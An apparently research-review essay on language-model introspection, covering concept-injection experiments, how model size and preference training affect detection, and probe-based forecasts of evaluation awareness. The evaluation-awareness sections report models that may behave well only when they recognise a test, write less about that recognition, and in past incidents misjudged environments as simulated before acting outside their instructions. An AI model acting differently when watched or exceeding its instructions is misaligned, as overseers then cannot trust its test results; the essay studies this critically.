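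*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. In December, Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined how a model's accuracy relates to its tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how much of the evidence hypotheses other than introspection could explain. The results were "fairly messy". Shiller judges that these alternatives can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it.

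That verdict depends partly on where the burden of proof lies. Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect current training methods to produce introspection, so an adequate alternative explanation counts against introspection. Someone who expected introspection to develop could read the same mixed results as signs of a weak ability that many prompts fail to bring out.

Outsiders cannot run this test on the models most likely to introspect, because concept injection requires access to a model's activations, and only Anthropic has that access for Claude. Shiller argues that an explanation for the results in open models puts the burden on companies to show that their own models are different. Results from open models cannot settle whether Claude introspects, because its lower rate of false alarms or its success on Lindsey's controls might reflect a better mechanism. But the existing Claude results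 do not establish such a mechanism, since Lindsey did not run the test that separates injections from altered prompts. Lindsey did show that Opus 4.1 could name an injected word and still copy out the sentence it was reading. That rules out one kind of confusion between activations and text, but the model never had to say where the injected word had come from.

### What would count as proof

The evidence supports the claim that, in some language models, injecting a concept into the activations produces an internal signal that something is unusual. With a suitable prompt, the model can report this before its own output reveals the concept. The model is doing more than repeating human talk about introspection, because the report depends on a change that is not visible in the text. However, the evidence does not show that the model represents the signal as a fact about its own processing.

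A higher detection rate would not close that gap. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model until it detected every injection and named 84% of the concepts. The training helped it only to a limited extent with other tasks that should draw on a model of itself, such as controlling which concepts it represents, so it had probably learned a narrow skill.

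Singh and colleagues describe evidence that would be stronger. The signal should generalise in a way that fits what it supposedly represents. If it means "my processing is abnormal", it should also respond to other abnormalities, such as researchers switching off part of a layer. The model should also use the signal for other purposes, such as lowering its confidence in an answer it computed during an injection. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" comes closest to this, though a simple check of whether a word matches earlier activations might explain the result.

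Finally, researchers should be able to distinguish what the signal represents from the cue that triggers it. For example, to rule out a signal that is triggered whenever activations exceed a certain size, they could enlarge the activations without injecting a concept, and inject a concept while keeping the activations at their normal size. Claude and Qwen respond weakly to random vectors, which already makes a pure size detector unlikely, but they could still be responding to other cues.

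Passing the three-option test would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, because a model might have learned separate signatures for injections and altered prompts. They ask for internal evidence that one process monitors another and that researchers can disrupt the monitoring without disrupting the task. For example, if researchers switched off the monitor in a model answering a geography question, the model should still give the same capital city but no longer notice an injection.

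## Whether size or training supplies the ability

If a small model cannot report a change to its own activations, it may be too small to do so, or its training may never have taught it to. Concept injection, which adds a vector for a concept to a model's activations, helps researchers distinguish these explanations. They can give the same test to models of several sizes, train a small model on the test, or test one large model at several points in its training.

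### A test without "yes" or "no"

Comparing models of different sizes requires a test that measures the same thing in every model, and the usual test, asking whether the model detects an injected thought, may not do so. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength, and measured how much each injection raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no". They then repeated the injections with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two sets of shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that the injections pushed this model towards "yes" whatever the question was.

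In an appendix, Hahami and colleagues report the same figures for different settings and a different control question, and conclude that the model was genuinely sensitive to the injection. That conclusion does not follow, because a general push towards "yes" would also make the two shifts rise and fall together.

Lindsey found no such bias in Claude Opus 4.1. If the bias is common in small models and rare in large ones, comparing raw detection rates would partly measure each model's tendency to output "yes". Hahami and colleagues therefore designed two tests in which that tendency does not help.

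In the first test, sentence localization, a model reads several numbered sentences while the researchers inject a concept into the activations for one of them, and the model must identify which one. The researchers repeat this for every position, so a model gains no advantage by always picking sentence 1. In the second test, strength comparison, the researchers make injections of different strengths into two sentences, and the model must identify which was stronger. They then swap the strengths and ask again.

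At its best layer and strength, the 1-billion-parameter Llama located the injection among five sentences no more than 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The 3-billion model reached about 65% and the 8-billion model about 88%. On strength comparison with abstract concepts, where guessing gives 50%, three of Google's Gemma 4 models, with roughly 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters, scored about 85%, 90% and 95%.

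### Why the size trend is hard to read

The Llama models differ in more than size. Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the comparison, and then distilling larger models into them. Pruning could have damaged whatever the 8B model uses to locate an injection. Distillation rewarded only matching the larger models' predictions, so it didn't directly train the smaller models to recover that ability. The 1B model also lost far more of the original network than the 3B model did, so its failure may be due to pruning rather than size.

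Differences in the type of post-training are a less likely explanation. According to Meta's documentation page *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, both small models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimization, with a recipe similar to the 8-billion-parameter model's.

The Gemma models are no cleaner a comparison, because the different sizes also differ in design.

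Alibaba's Qwen2.5 assistants provide a longer series, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In 24,600 trials with four concepts, a model passed an injection trial if it reported something unusual and identified the concept. It failed a control trial, which had no injection, if it reported noticing something or refused to take part.

| Model | Passed with an injection | Failed without one | Refused |
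|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 56.2% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 26.1% | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| 3 billion | 33.9% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 7 billion | 39.8% | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| 14 billion | 42.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 32 billion | 15.9% | 64.6% | 43.9% |
| 32 billion, specialised for code | 59.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Results improve steadily from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the general 32-billion model does worst of all, mainly because it often replied that an AI has no thoughts or feelings to report. When its refusals are excluded, its pass rate is 20 percentage points above its failure rate on control trials, about half the 14-billion model's margin of 41. The remaining trials are not a fair sample, however, because strong injections overrode the refusals. At the highest strength, the model refused in about two-thirds of control trials but never after an injection.

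The two 32-billion-parameter models show how much training can matter. The general model's margin is 20 points and the code model's is 58, a difference about three times as large as that between the 3- and 14-billion models. The exact margins deserve little weight, because the sweep used only four concepts and an injection can push a model to write about a concept without the model detecting anything. But the ability would seem to decline at 32 billion parameters if the series ended with the general model, and to keep growing if it ended with the code model.

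### Training models on their own altered activations

If size were the obstacle for the smallest Llama, training it on the test should not help much. Hahami and colleagues trained it on a ten-sentence version of the test, where guessing scores 10%. In each training example, they injected a vector into the model's activations for one sentence and adjusted the model to give that sentence's number a higher probability. The most effective training method used concept vectors and varied the injection layer.

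| Model | Average before | Average after | Best setting before | Best setting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% | 100% |

The averages cover every layer and strength tested, including injections that were too weak to matter or came so late in the network that little of their effect could reach the answer. Before training, the two larger models were already perfect at their best settings, so training made them succeed at more settings. The 1-billion-parameter model did not succeed at any setting before training, but afterwards it located every injection at its best setting.

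The earlier peaks of 20%, 65% and 88% came from the five-sentence test, so these figures are not comparable with them. At their best settings, the two larger models scored higher with ten sentences than with five, although ten should be harder. Hahami and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the exact peaks are uncertain.

The trained 1-billion model's lead over the larger ones does not show that small models learn this ability better. The training injections went into layers 0 to 15, which is all of the 1-billion model but only the first half of the 32-layer 8-billion model. The tests covered the full depth of each model, so many of the injections used to test the trained 8-billion model were at depths not included in its training.

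The small model learned a fairly specific skill. Training it on random vectors raised its average to only 14.9%, and always injecting concepts at the same layer raised it to 28.2%. Hahami and colleagues emphasise that the training also helped with strength comparison, which the model had not practised. Its average on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2% in the best case, but guessing scores 50%, so it went from worse than guessing to about as good. Its score at its best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence that some of the skill carried over.

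Hahami and colleagues describe the training as unlocking a capacity the model already had. The training could equally have built a new one, since it changed the attention and feedforward steps throughout the network. Either way, a network with 1 billion parameters can represent what the localization test requires, so the untrained model did not fail because it was too small.

In *Steering Awareness*, a similar experiment, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect and name injected concepts. They injected the concepts about two-thirds of the way through every network, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of injections. After training, each detected between 43.3% and 95.5% of injected concepts that were absent from the training data, and none reported an injection when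 its activations were unaltered.

Within a model family, larger models seemed to do better. Llama 3 reached 43.3% with 8 billion parameters and 86.9% with 70 billion, while Qwen2.5 reached 85.5% with 7 billion and 95.5% with 32 billion. But Gemma 2 reached 90.8% with 9 billion parameters, beating a Llama almost eight times its size. The gap between the two Llamas may also be unreliable, because in a separate comparison of injection layers, the 8-billion model detected 88% of injections at the same relative depth, about as many as the 70-billion model. Training made a large difference to every model, while the extra benefit of size was smaller and less certain.

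### What preference training changes

Ordinary post-training does not train models to detect injected concepts, yet some finished assistants can do it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which this ability appears. Across 500 concepts, the finished Gemma 3 27B detected 38% of injections on average and gave no false alarms. The pretrained-only version claimed an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a concept had been injected.

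They then tested OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models at each stage of training. Both the pretrained version and the version after supervised fine-tuning gave many false alarms and did not distinguish injection trials from control trials. After preference optimization, the false alarms almost vanished while the model still detected some injections. Its detection rate rose from 11.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8 points above it after preference optimization.

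Different stages use different data, so Macar and colleagues ran their own short training on the supervised version of OLMo, with 5,000 pairs of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises

loss = −log σ(β·m), where m = log[p(good)/p₀(good)] − log[p(bad)/p₀(bad)]

Here p is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, p₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, β is a constant, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Supervised fine-tuning raises p(good) without using the bad answer.

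DPO on these pairs moved the gap between detections and false alarms to +14.4 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone left it at −13.5. When Macar and colleagues randomly swapped the good and bad answers in half the pairs, the gap was +0.6, and when they swapped all of them, it was −21.8. Removing p₀ from the formula made little difference (+12.8), and another loss that contrasts good with bad answers did as well as DPO, so the improvement seems to come from the contrast.

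The subject of the answers mattered much less. Pairs about code alone, mathematics alone or science alone each produced a positive gap, and multilingual pairs alone produced a gap of 14.9 points. Macar and colleagues did not find out why preferences about ordinary answers should affect reports of injections. DPO applied to the pretrained Gemma produced a gap of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model, so Google's own post-training must have added something more.

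### A default "no" and what overrides it

Macar and colleagues traced how the finished Gemma produces its answer. They used a tool that breaks a feedforward step into many features, each responding to a particular pattern in the activations, and found that two groups of features mattered for the answer.

Features of the first kind, called gates, sit in the later layers and push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when there is no injection. Features of the second kind, called evidence carriers, number in the hundreds of thousands and are most common just after the injected layer. Each responds weakly to disturbances in certain directions. Some respond to a topic, such as geological terms after an injection of "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions in text. An injection activates many carriers, which together suppress the gates and allow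 the model to answer "yes".

Several interventions support this account:

- Returning the 200 strongest gates to their no-injection values during injection trials reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.
- Copying the gates' values from injection trials into ordinary trials made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.
- Returning the carriers to their no-injection values roughly doubled the activity of the main gate, which confirms that they normally suppress it.

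The detection mechanism is more than the "yes" bias that Hahami and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. For pairs of easily detected concepts, Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the two vectors and then its exact opposite. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, which could not happen if detection depended only on how far a vector pointed along a single "yes" direction.

In the pretrained Gemma, the main gate responded to injections much more weakly, so post-training apparently developed this part of the circuit. Post-training also held back the model's ability to detect injections. Refusing harmful requests depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. At a lower injection strength, removing that direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector of 5,376 numbers and added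 it permanently to one layer of the 27-billion-parameter model. On concepts absent from the vector's training, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

A change that small is unlikely to have built a detector from nothing. Macar and colleagues think the change mainly made the model more assertive when it had evidence. A low detection rate may therefore be a poor measure of what a network can detect when comparing models of different sizes.

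### Locating a disturbance before post-training

Even if the ability to detect injections comes from post-training, a pretrained model can have some access to changes in its activations. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The disturbances, dropout and Gaussian noise, carried no meaning. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, while Gaussian noise adds a random number to each one.

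All eight models tested, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, reached about 80% accuracy or more at suitable strengths, and most were perfect. The disturbances did not simply draw the models towards the altered sentence. For example, when asked which sentence was about animals, the models still chose correctly at strengths where they could locate the disturbance.

The pretrained OLMo did better than chance on this test, and every later version exceeded 95%. Accuracy stayed around chance for most of the first and longest stage of pretraining and rose only at its last checkpoints, although the model could answer simple questions about the sentences well before that. The released pretrained model did better still, but it had also been through two further stages, one with different data mixtures and one with longer texts, so more training of the same kind may not account for the whole improvement.

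Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* whether the information was missing before that or the model just failed to use it. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and altered one in the first layer by adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector. On the same trials, they trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations just before the model answered.

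| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released pretrained model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The first row was measured about 0.15% of the way through the first pretraining stage. Before any training, when the parameters were still random, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

An untrained network has no self-knowledge, so this result needs another explanation. Attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones even when its parameters are random, so a large disturbance leaves a trace at later positions. In a separate experiment with random networks, Rubin and colleagues removed the question and instructions and doubled the disturbance's relative strength. A probe still located the disturbance 31.5% of the time just after the sentences and 21.5% 256 tokens later. Blocking attention from the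 altered sentence to later positions removed the trace completely.

The probe had an advantage because it learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had to answer without examples. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model may not have understood the question. Rubin and colleagues also chose the injection layer and strength at which the released model answered best, which favours the last row. When they injected at layer 6 instead, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%, while the probe still reached 83.1%. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the same information when it answers.

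Even so, the result makes the localization test less significant. The information needed to pass is in the activations almost from the start, and a simple classifier can read it. A larger model that passes has learned to use a signal that was easy to find, which may not help it report on anything more complicated in its own processing.

### Detecting, locating and reporting

The studies appear to disagree about when the ability develops, partly because they test different things. All of them followed OLMo models with 32 billion parameters, so none of these changes came from adding parameters:

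| What the test requires | When OLMo first did it |
|---|---|
| A trace of the location that a probe can read | Before training, and almost perfectly soon after it began |
| Saying which sentence was disturbed | Late in pretraining |
| Saying "yes" more often as noise or dropout gets stronger | After supervised fine-tuning |
| Reporting an injected concept with few false alarms | After preference optimization |

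Locating a disturbance is easier than detecting one because the model can compare sentences and pick the one that stands out. To detect a disturbance in a single sentence, it needs a threshold for how unusual its activations must be before it answers "yes". Fornasiere and colleagues found that the pretrained OLMo had no useful threshold. It could locate a disturbance almost perfectly, but it answered the yes-or-no question at chance whether or not there was one.

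After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. Preference optimization then made "yes" answers rarer overall. They also became rarer for questions the model had no way to answer, such as whether an unseen coin had landed on heads, but not for questions whose answer was clearly yes. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that preference optimization made the model less likely to answer "yes" when uncertain, but no less sensitive to disturbances.

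This fits what Macar and colleagues found in Gemma, where post-training strengthened features that make the model answer "no" unless there is evidence against that answer, but it does not fully explain their OLMo results. Suppose a disturbance raises some internal signal by one standard deviation. A model that answers "yes" when the signal is above the midpoint between the normal and raised levels would detect 69% of disturbances, with 31% false alarms. A stricter model that answers "yes" only when the signal is at least two standard deviations above normal would detect 16%, with 2% false alarms. Greater strictness removes most false alarms, but the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate in both cases, so strictness cannot explain why the gap between the two rates changed from −11.5 points after supervised fine-tuning to +9.8.

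Either something else must have changed, or the negative gap was partly an artefact. Macar and colleagues counted garbled replies as failures to detect. Because injections cause garbled replies, a model that often says "yes" could score lower with an injection than without one. The two studies also used different tests. Fornasiere and colleagues altered every layer and gave the model two fixed answers to choose from, while Macar and colleagues added a single concept vector at one layer and judged free-form replies. Testing both kinds of disturbance with both kinds of question on the same versions of OLMo would show which difference matters.

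### What size contributes

Size has the least effect on the trace an injection leaves. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments with untrained networks, a probe located a somewhat weaker injection 30.5% of the time in a network with 32 billion parameters and 27.6% of the time in one with 7 billion. Greater size also doesn't ensure that the signal reaches the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the signal weakened in the final layers of all three models they examined, which had 32, 70 and 72 billion parameters.

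Larger models may be better at turning the trace into an answer. Before training on the task, the larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models mostly did better than the smaller ones, and in two families the larger model also learned more from the same training. Larger models may also be less sensitive to the wording of the test. When Macar and colleagues required a rigid answer format, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 stopped detecting most injections, but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 did not. Differences in the models' training or design could also explain each of these results, but together the results make some benefit from size plausible.

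The importance of preference optimization is compatible with the argument for scale, because a fixed training recipe can include it at every model size. Scaling up such a recipe may well produce a model that reports injections more reliably. After pretraining alone, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo could locate a disturbance but could not report whether one had occurred. No experiment has yet shown that a larger pretrained model would overcome this limitation without different training.

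To test this directly, researchers would train several sizes of one architecture identically, with several seeds per size, and test every model after each training stage. They would also have to scale the injections to each model's activations, since a vector of fixed length may overwhelm one network and barely affect another. If the smaller models had the same trace but used it less well, the difference would be due to size.

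## Whether gains in self-modelling can be forecast from smaller models

Training several sizes of one architecture would also show whether tests on the small models predict how the large ones will perform. Developers need such forecasts because they commit to a large model before they can test it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, shows how hard this is, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. With a formula for evaluation awareness as a function of size, developers could estimate roughly when to stop trusting their tests. One group reports such a formula, but later work on other model families does not support it.

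### Measuring evaluation awareness with a probe

Both studies use a linear probe, following a method that Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had applied to a single 70-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers begin with 203 pairs of short texts that contrast testing with deployment, which means ordinary use. For each layer of the network, they compute

v = average activations for testing − average activations for deployment

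and scale the result to length 1. To score a new prompt, they measure how far the activations at each token point along v, then average over the tokens. The new prompts are 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as deployment. One of them simply asks for a lecture on a project-planning method.

The usual measure of such a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and 0 is perfect separation with the two kinds in reverse order.

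### A power law across families

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report that evaluation awareness follows a power law from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they plotted how far the AUROC of the best layer's probe was from 0.5. They count 15 models but name only ten in the four families they kept: five Gemma 3 models, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS.

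The paper gives a smoothed trend line but no exponent or margin of error, so it can't be used to calculate a forecast for a larger model. A power law also can't hold indefinitely, because the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.10 at 1 billion parameters and grew with an exponent of 0.2, it would be 0.23 at 70 billion and reach the maximum at about 3 trillion, so the law would have to fail by that size.

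One problem with the measure is that a probe that consistently ranks tests as deployment scores as well as one that ranks them correctly. Picking the best layer also favours deep networks. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a useless probe falls within about 0.06 of 0.5 in 95% of cases, but the best of 80 layers will often be further away. Larger models tend to have more layers, so this could add a little to the trend. The result also depends on formatting. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three conversation templates with GPT-OSS, and the default gave a substantially higher peak than the others.

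Chaudhary and colleagues' most consequential choice was to exclude Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They did so because the best probes for these models were at unusual depths and other researchers had reported that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. The paper's appendix shows that evaluation awareness did not rise with model size in this family, so the exclusion removed the clearest evidence against the law.

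### Different trends within families

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, and also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from deployment. Depth in the table runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

| Model | Best probe's AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
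|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
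| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

The Qwen results show that forecasts from small models can be badly wrong. A straight line fitted to the three smallest models' AUROC against the logarithm of model size predicts about 0.84 at 7 billion parameters and 0.92 at 32 billion, but the actual values were 0.690 and 0.730. The drop in AUROC from 3 to 7 billion parameters is about three standard errors for a test with 400 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models is less than one standard error and may be due to chance.

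In Gemma 2, the signal weakened at each step in model size. This can't be attributed to size alone, because Google trained only the two smaller models by distillation.

Manek also checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of a question, none of the 11 models came close to reproducing the rest. All of them predicted the text of these questions less well than that of similar ones from the same dataset. These results are evidence against simple memorisation, although the comparison questions overlapped with the test questions. They don't rule out that the models had been trained on a lot of text about AI testing.

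These results refute a universal law, but they are weaker evidence about the families that Chaudhary and colleagues kept. Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while the earlier study used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Manek attributes the earlier result to sparse sampling, with one or two sizes per family, but the earlier study included five sizes of Gemma 3. Both studies found no steady rise in Qwen2.5, the only family they both tested.

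### How pooling can create a trend

A trend can appear across model families even if it holds within none of them. Suppose one family has models with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters and AUROCs of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66. A second family, with better training data, has models with 10, 30 and 70 billion parameters and AUROCs of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76. AUROC falls with size in both families. But a line fitted to all six models rises by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size, because the family with the better data also has the larger models.

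In Chaudhary and colleagues' data, differences between model families could be mistaken for an effect of size. Both models with 1 billion parameters or fewer are Gemmas, and the only model above 27 billion is a Llama. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the differences between families as minor, so the trend may still hold within some of them. They could check this by fitting a separate starting level for each family and estimating only how the signal changes with size. But nearly all the evidence would then come from Gemma 3, whose largest model they call an outlier, because the data include only two Phi-3 models, two Llama models and one GPT-OSS model.

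### What the probes fail to measure

The models' answers often did not reflect information that a probe could read. The 1-billion-parameter Llama had the strongest signal of all, yet its answers were no better than guessing, and 40% of its replies were unusable. The Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had the clearest signals in their family and also answered at chance. A weak linear signal does not prove that the information is absent, since the network may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

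The shift in depth raises a more basic doubt about forecasting from smaller models. Manek found that the best layer was generally late in small models and early in large ones, but the trend was uneven. The smallest Qwen peaked a third of the way through, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma peaked later than the 2-billion one. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may represent the test setting more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available in early layers.

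That is hard to reconcile with how early the peaks are. At a depth of 0.02 in the 48-layer Qwen 14B, the network has had at most one layer to combine the words, so a probe there is probably responding to vocabulary. The vector v is also poorly grounded at that depth, because Manek computed it from the activations at an answer letter, A or B, which encode little besides the letter so early in the network. A simpler explanation of the shift is that the vectors from later layers generalized poorly to the new prompts in the larger models, leaving crude differences in wording as the best available signal.

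Even a perfect score would not establish self-modelling. Manek asked the models about prompts given to "an AI assistant", so a model could answer without applying the answer to itself. Anyone who reads the prompts could do the same task. Evaluation awareness counts as a model's knowledge of its own situation only if the model concludes that it is being tested and that conclusion affects what it does.

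### Evaluation awareness in frontier models

Developers' reports on their strongest models come closer to measuring this, because they include what a model writes about its own situation during a test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. At the second-highest level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level.

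The increase can't be attributed to size, because OpenAI does not disclose how large either model is and describes changes to Astra's training that range from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Astra's rate also rose by 9.5 percentage points, to 50.6%, when the same network reasoned at maximum effort. That gain is about 70% as large as the difference between the two models.

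The rate of written remarks is also an uncertain measure of awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra wrote shorter reasoning than its predecessor and left more out. Among samples of similar length, Astra also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Written remarks could therefore become rarer in later models even as awareness increases.

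Apollo's figures come only from tests, so they don't measure how often a model mistakes real use for a test. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. Such a model is suspicious but wrong about its situation.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. This forecast may be right, but it is based on a series of releases in which size, data, training and reasoning may all have changed, so it doesn't show what would happen if only size increased.

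### From loss to abilities

Evaluation awareness might just be an awkward case, so it helps to know how well researchers can forecast ordinary abilities. The standard approach has two steps. Researchers first predict a larger model's loss, which follows a smooth law, and then convert the loss into a score on a task. In the simplest version of the second step,

score = a·e^(c·x) + b

where x measures how well the model predicts held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models.

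Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this form on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fell as the loss improved, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

A law that held in one experiment could also fail in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used by two research groups and found that three scaled differently between the groups. On a test of common sense, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a reading test, one group saw no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

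The text used to measure the loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of training data on a test of answering questions in conversation, which set looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or computer code. Nobody knows which text to use for self-modelling. A model's loss on encyclopedia articles may have little to do with whether it can report on its own activations.

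Other evidence is more encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that pretraining loss corresponds to a model's abilities as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the size, architecture or tokenizer changes. This is compatible with Lourie and colleagues' results. Even if all models lie on one curve from loss to ability, researchers who have seen only the part before a sharp bend cannot predict the rest.

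Post-training limits how well pretraining loss can predict self-modelling. The versions of OLMo before and after preference optimization have the same pretraining loss but different results on injected concepts, so a formula based only on that loss could not predict the difference.

### Fine-tuning as an early test

Abilities that small models do not show at all are the hardest to forecast, because scores at chance give no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got information from such models by training them further on the task itself. This made the ability appear at a higher loss, that is, in a weaker model, and the threshold moved further when they used more examples.

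They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

The score stays at B until the loss L falls to the threshold E, and then rises at a rate A. The threshold depends on the number of training examples D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fitted the constants to many fine-tuned versions of a small model. They then set D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the handful that fit in a prompt to forecast the loss at which a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning.

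They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of transformers, with four tasks on which the 3-billion-parameter model was at or near chance and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were not. Using only versions of the 3-billion model from different points in its training, they predicted the threshold on every task to within 0.1 in loss. An error of 0.1 can correspond to a large difference in model size. In the original Chinchilla formula, with 300 billion training tokens, reducing loss by 0.1 means going from 3 billion to about 14 billion parameters. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

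Snell and colleagues could forecast only a short way ahead. They could predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute on MMLU and math word problems, but needed about half on tests of common sense and grammar. They cite an OpenAI forecast that spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute, but for tasks on which the small models already did better than chance. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters (plausible range 250 to 500 billion). This prediction remains untested because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion.

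The method could in principle apply to self-modelling. Fine-tuning has already taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama to locate injected concepts, so researchers could vary the number of training examples and measure how the threshold moves. But Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already forming or speeds up its development. If it instead teaches a narrow trick, the forecast will predict performance on that trick rather than self-modelling. They also warn that their results may not carry over to models trained by distillation or with a different design.

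Self-prediction presents an extra difficulty because the right answers are not the same for every model, as they are on an exam. They depend on the model's own behaviour, which fine-tuning can change, so researchers would have to collect a new set of correct answers after every training run.

### What a sound forecast would need

A forecast of self-modelling has to start from a measure on which models cannot score well by relying on superficial cues. For evaluation awareness, test and real prompts should match in topic and wording. Researchers should compare each probe with one that uses only the input embeddings, and each model's judgments with those of another model given the same text. They should use separate prompts to choose each probe's layer and direction, and include real conversations to measure false alarms.

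A forecast should cover one model family with one training recipe and use several seeds at each size. If preference optimization creates the ability to report a state, researchers need to apply it to the small models too.

A forecast also has to beat a simple guess, such as assuming that every larger Qwen2.5 model will score the same as the 3-billion-parameter one. That guess is off by 0.10 at 7 billion parameters and by 0.06 at 32 billion. A straight line fitted to the three smallest models does worse, with errors of about 0.15 and 0.19.

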